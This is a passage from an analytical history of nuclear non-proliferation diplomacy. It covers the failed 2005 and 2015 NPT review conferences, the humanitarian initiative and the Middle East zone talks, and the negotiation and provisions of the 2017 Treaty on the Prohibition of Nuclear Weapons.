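Iran wanted to delete a long paragraph that called on it to ratify the Additional Protocol and dismantle its enrichment programme, arguing that it was cooperating with inspectors and should not be singled out. The United States and some of its allies opposed another paragraph, which proposed that NPT members stop nuclear transfers to Israel and keep Israeli scientists out of their nuclear laboratories. Both paragraphs were in square brackets, which usually mark text that delegates have not agreed on. The committee could have passed them on in that form, but Egypt and Iran insisted that only agreed reports could go forward, according to UNIDIR's *2005 NPT RevCon fails to agree on a consensus document*.

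Without agreement on the regional draft, the conference did not adopt the inspections report either. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had asked the conference to make the Additional Protocol the new standard for verifying compliance. The draft report urged every state to bring a protocol into force, but on the legal question it only noted a proposal that the protocol and a comprehensive agreement together were now "the verification standard" under Article III. It also noted the opposing view, that the protocol was a confidence-building measure. The proposal was therefore far from adoption even before the report failed. Duarte said several parties would have wanted progress on other subjects in return.

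The draft on withdrawal was a response to North Korea. Under it, a state leaving the treaty would remain liable for earlier violations, and any nuclear material it had acquired for peaceful purposes would have to stay under inspection. Egypt had submitted a late paper on universality, meaning treaty membership for every state, including Israel. When the committee did not take up the paper, Egypt refused to let the withdrawal text go forward, reportedly because delegates had not properly discussed a revised version.

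The committee's Swedish chair dropped the withdrawal text and was about to gavel through the rest of the report, which covered nuclear energy, when the United States objected to it. Potter thinks the senior American official in the room probably made a mistake. The report contained little that should have troubled the United States, and American officials had helped develop one of the ideas it supported, reducing the civilian use of highly enriched uranium, which terrorists could use in a crude bomb.

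On disarmament, the draft repeated the nuclear-weapon states' "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals but was otherwise fairly mild. The United States still marked for deletion almost the entire section on practical steps.

### Competing explanations

Johnson criticises nearly everyone but thinks the American refusal to acknowledge the 2000 outcome doomed the conference. In her account, the United States created the agenda dispute in 2004 and then kept a low profile while others took the blame for the delay. Cirincione (2005), in *Failure in New York*, says that close American allies, including Britain, France, Canada and Australia, were willing to trade faster disarmament for tougher enforcement. The United States had detailed proposals on withdrawal, but these made no progress because it was blocking discussion of other states' concerns. He describes an "unholy alliance" in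 which the United States prevented a real discussion of disarmament and Iran prevented one of its own nuclear programme.

The US government blamed Egypt. At a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives on 9 June 2005, Rademaker said that on procedure Egypt was "second to none in creating obstacles". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Potter, who also criticises the United States, was struck by the same thing. Potter thinks the familiar picture of nuclear-weapon states against everyone else misses how divided the groups were internally. Egypt often acted alone and frustrated attempts by other NAM members to compromise. Delegates suggested several motives:

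- disappointment that nothing had come of the 1995 resolution on the Middle East;
- worry about Iran's nuclear programme;
- a campaign for a seat on an enlarged Security Council;
- the appeal of defiance to voters at home.

Johnson sees Egypt more favourably. She thinks its tactics were sometimes inept but that it was trying to protect the treaty's bargain, while Iran and the United States were protecting their own nuclear options.

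The third criticism is of Duarte's leadership. Johnson faults him for not attempting separate decisions on particular subjects, a method that had worked in 1995. Duarte replied that he had tried to put together a short declaration but found no support for it, and that a president cannot "manufacture or impose solutions". He had also avoided isolating a lone objector because he thought "consensus minus one" would divide the parties further. This is a reasonable defence of how he ended the conference, but a less convincing one of his handling of 6 May, when an open debate might have shown how few states shared the American objection.

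Each explanation seems to fit a different part of the failure. The American position was probably enough to prevent a full final document, because the United States rejected even a mild text on disarmament and the NAM would not accept a weaker one. The five nuclear-weapon states also failed to issue a joint statement because the United States refused a Russian request to endorse the test ban. Several diplomats told Arms Control Today that more time would not have helped, and Potter agrees.

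Egyptian and Iranian obstruction better explains why the parties could not forward even unagreed drafts about withdrawal and inspections. Better leadership might have rescued a separate decision on a less divisive subject, such as highly enriched uranium. The bad political climate alone does not explain the failure. The climate was also bad in 2000, after the US Senate's vote against the test ban and the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests, but the main governments responded then by looking harder for compromises.

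### Why some states preferred no document

Many governments that wanted disarmament were not sorry to leave without a text. The promises of 1995 and 2000 had no legal force, so they depended on the parties continuing to treat them as current. If the 2005 conference had agreed a document that welcomed reductions in general terms and omitted the test ban, a nuclear-weapon state could have called it the parties' latest agreed view and dismissed the thirteen steps as outdated. Rademaker was already dismissing them without such a text. If the conference agreed nothing, the steps would remain the most recent standard that all five nuclear-weapon states had accepted. *Spineless NPT Conference Papers Over Cracks and Ends with a Whimper* (Johnson, 2005) made this argument on the final day.

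The non-nuclear-weapon states also could not take back the permanent extension they had accepted in exchange for the 1995 package. Duarte recalled several parties saying in 2005 that they regretted agreeing to the extension.

Egypt's ambassador to the UN, Maged Abdelaziz, told Arms Control Today that his country had been preserving the "balance of commitments" between the two classes of state. An Egyptian delegate was franker in private, according to an American diplomat's record of the conversation in a leaked U.S. Embassy Cairo cable, *Egypt Comfortable with "Non-Result" of NPT RevCon* (2005). The delegate said Egypt could accept "nothing less than 2000" and was satisfied with the outcome. He thought the Americans should be too, and told them, "We did your work for you."

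He was probably right. The United States avoided new disarmament commitments, and Iran avoided criticism. Egypt used its veto to defend promises made to the non-nuclear-weapon states, but the result also suited the United States, which had disowned those promises.

Blocking a weaker text kept the old wording intact, but it could not make anyone carry it out. It also hurt the states that did the blocking. The parties reached no agreement on North Korea's announced withdrawal. Potter expected the failure to reinforce some American officials' preference for small "coalitions of the willing" over negotiations among 188 parties. The New Agenda Coalition, so effective in 2000, could not agree on its own closing statement.

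## 2010 to 2015: the humanitarian initiative and the failed 2015 conference

The 2010 review conference avoided the agenda dispute that had taken up much of the 2005 meeting. On the first day, 3 May, the parties adopted an agenda that named both the 1995 decisions and the 2000 final document, as Egypt had insisted on in 2005. At the end of the month they agreed on a final document, published by the United Nations (2010), with a plan of 64 actions: 22 on disarmament, 24 on inspections and other measures against the spread of nuclear weapons, and 18 on civil nuclear energy. The document also reaffirmed that the thirteen steps of 2000 were still valid, which the Bush administration had denied.

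Two other passages had more influence on what followed. In one, the parties expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". In the other, they promised a 2012 conference of all Middle Eastern states on making the region a zone free of nuclear weapons and all other weapons of mass destruction.

### Which promises the parties kept

| Promise in 2010 | Position when the 2015 conference met |
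|---|---|
| The United States and Russia would seek early entry into force of New START, their treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons | Kept in February 2011 |
| The nuclear-weapon states would report on their disarmament efforts in 2014 | Kept |
| The nuclear-weapon states would ratify the test ban | The United States and China had not |
| Talks would begin on ending production of fissile material for weapons | No talks |
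| The 18 parties without a comprehensive safeguards agreement would bring one into force | Six more agreements in force |
| The UN and the sponsors of the 1995 resolution would appoint a facilitator and a host for the Middle East conference | Kept in October 2011 |
| All the states of the Middle East would attend a conference in 2012 | It never met |

The promises governments kept were mostly the easier ones. Presidents Obama and Medvedev had signed New START before the conference opened, and submitting a report committed a government to very little. The test ban needed votes in the US Senate that Obama did not have, and the fissile material talks needed consensus in the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating body in Geneva that had been deadlocked for years.

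Analysts disagree about how much the plan offered. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016) thought its disarmament actions went further beyond earlier outcomes than its actions on inspections or civil energy did. Meier (2015), in *The 2015 NPT Review Conference Failure*, thought the plan did little more than confirm the status quo. Few of the disarmament actions had a deadline, so a nuclear-weapon state could usually say it was still working on them. By 2015 the five nuclear-weapon states were calling the plan a "road map" and its commitments "recommendations".

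### From deterrence to the effects of a detonation

Diplomats had usually discussed disarmament in terms of deterrence, asking whether nuclear weapons prevent war and how many a state could give up without weakening its defence. Governments with nuclear weapons have an advantage in that discussion because they know the most about their own forces and can say that any proposed cut would endanger their security.

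After 2010 a group of governments, working with the Red Cross and disarmament campaigners, asked instead what a nuclear detonation would do to people. *Changing the discourse on nuclear weapons* (Minor, 2016) describes this as an attempt to shift the debate from theories of strategic stability to the weapons themselves. In *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW*, Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat who was one of the main organisers, traces the effort to the sentence in the 2010 document.

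The new question gave other states a stronger claim to be heard. If smoke and radiation cross borders, a country without nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed enemies still has an interest in what the nuclear-armed states do. Doctors, climate scientists and relief agencies could also speak with authority about the effects without access to military secrets. Sixteen states signed the first joint statement on the subject in 2012, and 159 signed a later one in April 2015.

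Norway, Mexico and Austria each hosted a conference. The table gives the main conclusions from the chairs' summaries: the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chair’s summary Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), Mexico's *Second Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014) and Austria's *Report and Summary of Findings of the Conference* (2014).

| Conference | States | Help after a detonation | Risk of a detonation | Next step, according to the chair |
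|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, March 2013 | 127 | Unlikely that anyone could respond adequately | Not among the main points | Continue the discussion |
| Nayarit, February 2014 | 146 | Nobody has the capacity, and nobody could create it | Growing | Begin talks on a legally binding instrument |
| Vienna, December 2014 | 158 | Adequate capacity is unlikely ever to exist | Unacceptable, even if the probability is low | Most delegations wanted an agreed legal framework for elimination |

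The five nuclear-weapon states stayed away from the Oslo and Nayarit conferences. The United States first attended in Vienna, according to the Arms Control Association's *Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons Conference in Vienna*. Britain also attended, and France was the only European Union member that did not.

### How strong the findings were

The finding about relief is the hardest to dispute. A detonation over a city would destroy hospitals and emergency services, and radiation would make it dangerous for outside rescuers to enter. The Vienna summary adds that preparation could still reduce the harm, for instance after a terrorist attack with a crude nuclear device.

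The climate finding depends on how many weapons explode. Burning cities could put enough soot into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight, cool the planet and reduce harvests in countries far from the war. Scientists described this "nuclear winter" in the 1980s, and critics ridiculed it. In an article for the European Leadership Network, a group of security experts and former officials, Sauer says newer studies show that the early theories were wrong but did not exaggerate. The Vienna summary says that the effects of "a nuclear weapon detonation" could threaten humanity's survival, which is plausible for a large nuclear war but not for one bomb.

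The Nayarit and Vienna summaries list human error, cyberattacks on command systems, and weapons kept ready to launch at short notice as sources of accident risk. The Vienna summary also says that the risks "increase over time", which could mean either that the cumulative risk grows or that the annual risk does. If the chance of a detonation were a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one would be about 10% over a decade and 40% over fifty years, although no single year had become more dangerous. Showing that the annual risk is rising would require evidence that command systems or relations between nuclear-armed states are getting worse, which the summaries assert but do not measure.

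The nuclear-weapon states rejected most of this. France's ambassador said in 2015 that there had been "no new information" on the effects of nuclear weapons for decades, according to Fihn, who then led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. The objection has some force, because physicians and physicists had been describing these effects since 1945. But old evidence can still matter, and the review conferences had never before given this evidence much attention.

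A stronger objection is that a supporter of deterrence can accept all the evidence presented at the conferences about the effects of nuclear weapons and reply that these effects are why nuclear-armed states avoid fighting one another. The humanitarian case then depends on how likely deterrence is to fail, compared with how much more often great powers would go to war without it. The sessions on accidents partly addressed the likelihood of failure, but the conferences included little about how often great powers would otherwise go to war. They showed that a failure of deterrence would be a disaster for states that had never consented to the risk, which is a strong argument for giving those states a say but does not establish that abolition would be safer.

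### The "legal gap" and the Humanitarian Pledge

Austria ended the Vienna conference by reading out a pledge that went further than its own summary of the meeting. Austria (2014) made the pledge "solely in her national capacity", so governments that disagreed could not block it. Austria promised to look for ways to "fill the legal gap", which it saw as an obstacle to banning and eliminating nuclear weapons. It also offered to work with others to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" them (also quoted by the European Leadership Network).

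The supposed gap was that in 2014 no treaty banned nuclear weapons for all its parties on the same terms, as conventions of 1972 and 1993 did for biological and chemical weapons. The NPT exempts five states, and the regional treaties apply only within their zones. Article VI of the NPT requires the parties to negotiate "effective measures" for disarmament but does not specify them, and supporters of the pledge argued that a legal prohibition could be one.

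Rauf, in *The 2015 Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference*, lists four ways of closing the gap that the New Agenda Coalition and others proposed:

- a comprehensive convention, which would ban nuclear weapons and also set out how states would dismantle them and verify the result;
- a shorter treaty that banned the weapons and left most of those details for later;
- a framework of separate agreements that supported one another;
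- a combination of these.

The choice mattered because the nuclear-armed states would have to help design a comprehensive convention, but other states could write a simple ban without them.

The five nuclear-weapon states and most umbrella states preferred a "step-by-step" or "building blocks" approach, starting with the test ban and a treaty on fissile material. They could cite the 2010 document, which says disarmament should rest on "increased and undiminished security for all". They saw no legal gap, since Article VI already obliged them to negotiate and a new treaty would not bind any state that refused to sign it.

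That is true, but the steps they preferred had been on the agenda since 1995 and were still stuck. The Mexican chair at Nayarit argued that states had eliminated other weapons after outlawing them. The chemical weapons ban is a weaker precedent for a treaty written without the nuclear-armed states than for a comprehensive convention, because the United States and the Soviet Union, which owned the most chemical weapons, took part in negotiating it.

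Austria invited others to join its pledge, which became the Humanitarian Pledge in May 2015. Support grew quickly:

- December 2014: Austria alone.
- 22 May 2015, the last day of the review conference: 107 states.
- Soon afterwards: 108, according to CNDP's *Humanitarian Pledge*, an Indian disarmament coalition's copy of the text.
- Eventually: 127.

These numbers are lower than the 159 for the humanitarian statement because the statement committed its signatories to less. A government could agree that nobody should ever use nuclear weapons again and still not want a new treaty. Japan, an umbrella state, signed the statement but not the pledge. The pledge's supporters also had different aims. According to Meier, some hoped to push the nuclear-weapon states into taking the agreed steps, while others had given up on those steps and wanted to negotiate a ban outside the NPT.

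The disagreement also split the European Union, which included France and Britain as well as Austria and Ireland. For the first time since 1997, its members could not agree on the main issues before a review conference. The EU had often helped arrange compromises at these conferences, but in 2015 it submitted papers only on uncontroversial subjects.

### The Middle East zone since 1974

Iran and Egypt first proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East at the UN General Assembly in 1974. Egypt widened the idea in 1990 to include chemical and biological weapons. Five years later, the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution supporting the zone as part of the deal to make the NPT permanent.

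Little happened until 2010, when the parties agreed to hold the conference in 2012. The three sponsors and the UN secretary-general chose Finland as host and the Finnish diplomat Jaakko Laajava as facilitator. In November 2012 the United States announced that the conference would not take place, because the region's governments had not agreed on acceptable conditions. Egypt walked out of an NPT preparatory meeting in Geneva the following spring in protest, but no other state in the region joined it.

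Laajava then held five rounds of consultations in 2013 and 2014, and Israel attended all of them, but the participants could not agree on an agenda. Israel wanted to discuss regional security first, arguing that disarmament could follow only once its neighbours were less of a threat. Most of the other participants saw this as a way to avoid discussing Israel's nuclear weapons, an issue the Arab states refused to postpone. Each position made sense for the government that held it, but together they left no obvious starting point.

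### Three plans for a zone conference

At the 2015 review conference, which opened in New York on 27 April, Egypt and the other Arab states proposed to replace the whole process. Their plan would have ended the facilitator's job and the sponsors' role in organising the conference. The sponsors at first proposed to continue as before. Russia then broke with the United States and Britain and put forward a compromise based largely on Egyptian ideas, and the conference president, Taous Feroukhi of Algeria, used much of it in her draft. Meier compares the proposals:

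| | Arab states | The three sponsors | President's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Within 180 days, with one possible delay of 90 days | As soon as possible | By 1 March 2016 |
| Who convenes it | UN secretary-general | The sponsors, with the facilitator | UN secretary-general |
| How it decides | Consensus not necessary | Arrangements "freely arrived at" | Consensus |
| Purpose | Negotiate a zone treaty | A first step towards a zone | Begin a continuous process towards a treaty |

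The draft was much closer than the Arab plan to the American position on how decisions would be made. Israel could block any result if it attended, but it might no longer be able to stop the conference from meeting. Under the draft, the region's states had to agree on an agenda by consensus, but the text also seemed to suggest that the conference would go ahead if they failed, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Dominated by Nuclear Disarmament Debates, the NPT Review Conference Fails* (2015).

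Andrea Berger, writing for the European Leadership Network (2015), notes that the 2010 document called for a conference "to be attended by all States of the Middle East", while the 2015 draft specified only who would be invited. It was also unclear whether the sponsors would have any say over the agenda. Washington thought it might be blamed if Israel stayed away, without having any way to shape the meeting into one Israel would want to attend.

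### The last day in New York

Feroukhi had spent the final week in private talks with about 20 delegations, and circulated her draft at about two in the morning on 22 May. Delegates had little time to consult their governments before the closing session that evening. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the text. Their reasons appear in the United Nations' *Consensus Eludes Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference* (2015) and in Rauf's account of the day, SIPRI's *2015 Review Conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015):

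- The United States objected to "arbitrary" deadlines, said the initiative for a zone had to come from all the region's states, and accused Egypt of refusing to give up "unworkable conditions". It declared that the 2010 mandate for a conference had expired.
- Britain said the Middle East was the only obstacle to agreement and that the text was not satisfactory.
- Canada said the draft tried to "impose" an outcome on the region, including Israel, and called the March date unworkable.

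Iran, speaking for the NAM, asked for a suspension. An hour later it said that three delegations had wasted the conference to protect a single state outside the treaty. Egypt's representative said his country had been flexible and the three had deliberately blocked the text. He called it a sad day for the NPT and said it exposed the "fallacy" of the 1995 process. Two of the three governments had sponsored the resolution that process was based on. The next day Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, reportedly thanked all three, according to openDemocracy's *NPT* (2015).

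The American worry about a conference without Israel was reasonable, since a Middle East zone that left out the region's only nuclear-armed state would achieve little. The complaint about an imposed outcome is harder to accept, because the draft required consensus for any decision. In a 2015 essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Rauf adds that meeting without an agreed agenda was not unusual, since NPT members had done so at a preparatory session in 2007. Egypt had also seen planning stall when every state had to agree before a meeting could begin. Still, its opening demands were a poor way to win over two sponsors whose help it needed.

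The United States had accepted language on the zone in 2010 over Israel's objections. Berger suggests that one reason it did not do so again in 2015 was that relations between the two governments were already strained, and pressing Israel to attend within nine months would have strained them further.

### Zone talks without Israel

Berger expected Egypt to seek a mandate in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Arab states did so in 2018, and the Assembly asked the secretary-general to hold a one-week conference in New York every year until it produces a treaty (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The first session met in November 2019.

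Israel has stayed away from the conference, which has not yet produced a treaty. UNIDIR's *Sixth Session of the Conference* reports that 22 of the 24 members attended in November 2025, all except Israel and Comoros. Of the five nuclear-weapon states, all but the United States came as observers. Delegates discussed security assurances, how to settle disputes, and cooperation with the existing zones. Oman chaired the seventh session, which opened in New York in November 2026, according to the Oman Observer's *Oman chairs conference on ME zone free of WMD* (2026).

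Moving to the General Assembly gave the Arab states a conference that nobody could cancel, but it has not given them any influence over Israel's weapons. A nuclear ban among the 23 other members would mostly repeat what those states already accepted under the NPT. The talks could still prepare inspection and dispute rules for a time when Israel is willing to join, though after seven sessions Israel does not look close to joining.

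### Unhappy with the text but unwilling to block it

Most of the debate in New York had been about disarmament rather than the Middle East. The NAM proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons in three five-year phases ending in 2030. South Africa compared the division between nuclear haves and have-nots to apartheid (Wan, 2015, *Why the 2015 NPT Review Conference Fell Apart*). The five nuclear-weapon states rejected proposals for a legal prohibition.

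The president's draft gave the 159 states behind the humanitarian initiative very little. It largely repeated the 2010 plan and omitted the many calls for a ban. Berger finds only two concrete actions on disarmament: the nuclear-weapon states would report twice in the next five years, and a working group operating by consensus would discuss disarmament. Thailand and Singapore complained that the final text left out paragraphs delegates had already agreed on.

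Yet the James Martin Center judged four days after the conference that none of these states had seemed ready to block the draft, and the closing speeches mostly support that judgement. Before the United States had spoken, Tunisia said that the Arab states would accept the draft. The NAM said the same afterwards, when its claim could no longer be tested. Brazil, which had endorsed the pledge, thought the text was positive on balance.

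Rauf is less sure. His essay describes sighs of relief among some non-nuclear-weapon states, because the American objection had spared them from raising their own. Berger also thinks a group of them might have blocked the text. Nobody can settle this now, but their relief doesn't prove that they planned to object, and no delegation is on record as having such a plan. The humanitarian states also had a reason not to block the text. They had spent years presenting themselves as the treaty's most loyal members, and a veto would have let the nuclear-weapon states blame them for its failure.

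They also had less need to block than Egypt had in 2005, when the promises of 2000 were at stake. The Humanitarian Pledge did not depend on the review conference, so its supporters could accept a disappointing text and continue their work elsewhere. Costa Rica's delegate told the closing session that democracy had come to nuclear disarmament through the humanitarian conferences, even if it had not yet reached the NPT.

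So the immediate cause of the conference's failure was that two of the treaty's sponsors protected a nuclear-armed state that had never joined the treaty. Most of the speeches were about a different inequality, the unequal bargain between the five nuclear-weapon states and the rest, which did not directly cause the failure.

The failure may still have helped the campaign for a ban. The working group proposed in the draft would have operated by consensus, giving every nuclear-weapon state a veto over its conclusions. After the draft failed, the dissatisfied states took the question to the General Assembly, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. A majority there could set up a working group on its own terms, and two years later most of the pledge's supporters voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons.

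## 2016 and 2017: negotiating the nuclear ban treaty

The states that wanted to ban nuclear weapons needed a forum where the nuclear-armed states could not block them. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where such treaties are usually negotiated, was still deadlocked by its consensus rule. In the UN General Assembly, every member has one vote, nobody has a veto, and a majority can call a conference and choose its rules.

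Nystuen, Egeland and Hugo (2018), in *The TPNW*, point out that the NPT and the test ban treaty also went through the Assembly by vote, the test ban after opponents had blocked it in Geneva. Many governments had also recently had a bad experience with consensus. The conference that drafted the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, on exports of conventional weapons, required consensus, and its negotiators weakened the text considerably to satisfy the last objectors.

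The comparison with the NPT is limited because the United States and the Soviet Union had largely written that treaty and wanted it to pass. The ban's supporters were ready to proceed without any of the states whose weapons they hoped to eliminate.

### A demand for a vote backfires

In December 2015 the Assembly set up a working group on nuclear disarmament, open to all states, which met in Geneva in 2016. No nuclear-armed state attended, but 24 of NATO's 28 members did. Most umbrella states again argued for a "building blocks" approach, which would postpone a full convention until arsenals had shrunk to a minimum.

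Rauf's *Initiatives and multilateral treaties on nuclear disarmament, non-proliferation and arms control* describes the last day, 19 August. Delegates seemed ready to accept a compromise report, which noted that a majority of states wanted to start negotiating a ban in 2017 but did not itself recommend negotiations. Australia then demanded a vote instead of accepting the report by consensus. Guatemala responded with an amendment recommending negotiations, the majority adopted it, and the amended report passed.

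Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa took the recommendation to the General Assembly. Four of the six also belonged to the New Agenda Coalition. Their resolution went to the First Committee, where all UN members debate disarmament, and then to the full Assembly.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working group report, 19 August 2016 | 68 | 22 | 13 | None attended |
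| First Committee, 27 October 2016 | 123 | 38 | 16 | North Korea for; China, India and Pakistan abstained; the other five against |
| General Assembly, 23 December 2016 | 113 | 35 | 13 | The same, except that North Korea did not vote |
| Adoption of the treaty, 7 July 2017 | 122 | 1 | 1 | None attended |

Support fell between October and December mainly because 16 fewer states voted. The official record of the December vote lists Albania, Estonia and Italy in favour, although all three were NATO members that had voted against in October. None of them took part in the negotiations, so these votes were probably mistakes.

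In its resolution *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2016), the UN General Assembly called a conference to negotiate a binding ban on nuclear weapons, as a step towards eliminating them. It invited every UN member, along with international organisations and civil society. Delegates had to do their best to reach consensus, but if they failed, two-thirds of those voting could adopt a treaty.

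France and Russia complained that abandoning consensus would damage disarmament diplomacy. The usual reply is that a vote on a treaty's text binds nobody, because each government still decides whether to join. This answers the legal complaint but not Pakistan's complaint that a treaty made without the main nuclear powers would have no practical effect.

### American pressure on allies

On 17 October 2016, ten days before the First Committee voted, the US mission to NATO sent a paper to allies and partners. In it, the United States asked them to vote against negotiations and "not to merely abstain" (Reif, 2016, *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks*). It said that efforts to ban nuclear weapons immediately, or to delegitimise deterrence, were "fundamentally at odds" with NATO's basic policies. If talks began anyway, it wanted its allies to stay out of them, according to the International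 Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN, 2016).

The paper also warned that a ban could affect states that never joined it, even before it took effect. A reader's comment on Arms Control Law's *U.S. Pressured NATO States to Vote No to the Ban Treaty* (2016) quotes the reasoning that a state must avoid defeating a treaty's purpose once it has signed, even before ratifying it. The Carnegie Endowment (2017), an American research institute, wrote that a ban could put pressure on NATO's European hosts of American nuclear weapons to send them home or to stop buying aircraft that can carry them.

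ICAN saw a contradiction here, since American officials were saying in public that a ban without the nuclear-armed states would achieve nothing. But the two claims are compatible, because a treaty the United States never joined would not remove any of its warheads but could still deprive it of bases and help from allies that did join.

The Dutch peace organisation PAX replied that the American paper treated the working group's list of suggestions as if it were a draft treaty. PAX's *NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016) said that a ban would leave members free to take part in alliances and joint operations. The final treaty partly supports both sides, since it does not prohibit belonging to an alliance but does prohibit much of NATO members' cooperation on nuclear weapons.

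In October, every NATO member voted against the resolution except the Netherlands, which abstained after the lower house of its parliament pressed the government to vote in favour. Sweden, which was cooperating more closely with NATO but had not yet joined, voted yes. It is hard to tell how many votes the American paper changed, because most of the NATO members that voted no had already opposed a ban in the working group that summer.

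### Four weeks in New York

The conference met from 27 to 31 March and from 15 June to 7 July 2017, with Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica as president. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did 28 of NATO's 29 members, and Australia, Japan and South Korea, which also rely on American nuclear weapons. The Netherlands attended, largely because of a 2016 motion in its parliament, according to the British research institute Chatham House (2021).

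ICAN started in 2007 by promoting a comprehensive convention that could take effect only if every nuclear-armed state ratified it. It later switched to a simpler ban that other states could adopt first. Nystuen and colleagues trace this idea to the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, which had produced treaties without the largest military powers. ICAN's supporters hoped a ban would stigmatise nuclear weapons in the same way and give other governments a legal standard to cite.

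OPANAL, the agency that oversees the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone, supplied the first working paper on the UN's published list. The International Committee of the Red Cross gave the delegates a paper on what the treaty should contain. Its influence is visible in the treaty's preamble, which bases the ban on humanitarian law and names the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement among those who worked for it.

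On 7 July Whyte Gómez could have adopted the text without a vote, but the Netherlands asked for one. *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) lists the Dutch objections: the treaty conflicted with the country's NATO duties, parts of it were unverifiable, and it might undermine the NPT. Singapore abstained because the text left out provisions it wanted. The other 122 states, including Egypt, Iran and Saudi Arabia, voted in favour, though their votes did not commit them to sign the treaty.

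The United States, Britain and France said the same day that the treaty would not lead to "the elimination of a single nuclear weapon". Its supporters mostly agreed that no arsenal would shrink soon. Austria's ambassador said the treaty laid a foundation and that adopting it was only the beginning.

### What members promise not to do

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) imposes the same prohibitions on all its members. Under Article 1 of the treaty's text, they promise never under any circumstances to:

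- develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices;
- transfer them, or control over them, to anyone;
- receive them, or control over them, from anyone;
- use them or threaten to use them;
- help, encourage or induce anyone to do something the treaty prohibits;
- seek or receive help with a prohibited activity;
- allow anyone to station, install or deploy them on territory under their control.

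Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT had already promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. The ban treaty went further by prohibiting use, threats and stationing, and by broadly prohibiting help to others. The ban on help matters most to umbrella states. Norwegian People's Aid judges in its *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026) that all 33 umbrella states acted in 2025 in ways this ban would forbid, such as by endorsing nuclear doctrines or joining nuclear strike exercises.

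**Threats.** The first draft, in May 2017, banned the use of nuclear weapons but not threats to use them. Some delegations thought a separate ban unnecessary because the UN Charter already prohibits threats of force. Others wanted one because deterrence depends on the threat of nuclear attack, and the final treaty does ban threats. Which threats it covers is less clear. Norwegian People's Aid found that no state's conduct in 2025 was incompatible with the ban, even though some governments used aggressive language and nine states had policies of deterrence. It evidently does not count a standing policy of deterrence as a threat. On that reading, the ban on helping or encouraging others restricts umbrella states much more than the ban on threats does.

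**Transit and financing.** Cuba and Iran supported a ban on moving nuclear weapons through members' territory and on financing them. Brazil and Mexico opposed it, and Whyte Gómez left it out of the text. A transit ban would have been hard to apply, since navies rarely reveal which ships carry nuclear weapons. The regional treaties also let each member decide whether to allow ship visits. A government that knowingly serviced a ship carrying nuclear weapons might still break the ban on assistance, but the treaty does not settle this.

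**Testing.** The May draft banned nuclear explosions, in wording close to that of the 1996 test ban treaty. Some delegations feared that a second test ban, without the first one's monitoring network, would compete with it. Others wanted to also prohibit experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. As a compromise, the final treaty includes "test" in its list of banned activities without defining it, and the preamble calls the 1996 treaty vitally important. Members can still disagree about whether a computer simulation or a small laboratory experiment counts as a test.

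Sweden had also submitted a paper on how to define a nuclear weapon. The treaty contains no definition, but it covers "other nuclear explosive devices", which closes the loophole for peaceful explosions that Argentina and Brazil once claimed under the Latin American treaty.

### Two ways in for a nuclear-armed state

A nuclear-armed state can disarm before or after joining. The requirements in Article 4 differ:

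| | Destroy, then join | Join, then destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Gone before membership begins | Off operational status immediately, then destroyed by a deadline the members set |
| Plan | None needed | Submitted within 60 days, then negotiated and approved by the members |
| Verification | An international authority checks that the programme is irreversibly gone | The same authority negotiates the plan and verifies that the state carries it out |
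| IAEA safeguards | Talks begin within 180 days, and the agreement takes effect within 18 months of joining | Talks begin by the time the plan is complete, and the agreement takes effect within 18 months of their start |

A state that hosts another country's nuclear weapons can also join, and must then have them removed promptly, by a deadline the members set.

The treaty does not name the authority that would verify disarmament or say how it would work. Nystuen and colleagues argue that it made little sense to negotiate detailed procedures without the states that would have to follow them. This is a fair defence of a first step, but the omission means a government cannot tell from the treaty what disarming would involve.

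The second route leaves a gap in inspections. A state could spend years dismantling its weapons before any new safeguards agreement applied, even to its civil plants, and might hide material in the meantime. Giorgou (2018), who helped to run the safeguards talks as an adviser to the Irish government, acknowledges the gap in *Safeguards Provisions in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. She replies that the members could write interim inspections into the disarmament plan, and that the negotiators could not agree on whether the IAEA's mandate allowed it to monitor disarmament. The treaty does not guarantee interim inspections, so the members would have to insist on them.

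### Victims, withdrawal and other treaties

Article 6 requires each member to help people under its jurisdiction who have suffered from the use or testing of nuclear weapons. This includes medical care, psychological support and help with taking part in social and economic life. Members must also take steps to clean up contaminated land they control. The main duty therefore falls on affected countries, such as Kazakhstan and Kiribati, even though other governments carried out the tests there.

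Article 7 partly corrects this. Members able to help must do so, and any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons has a responsibility to assist the countries it affected. But the states that carried out almost all the tests have not joined, so the treaty gives Kiribati no claim against Britain or the United States.

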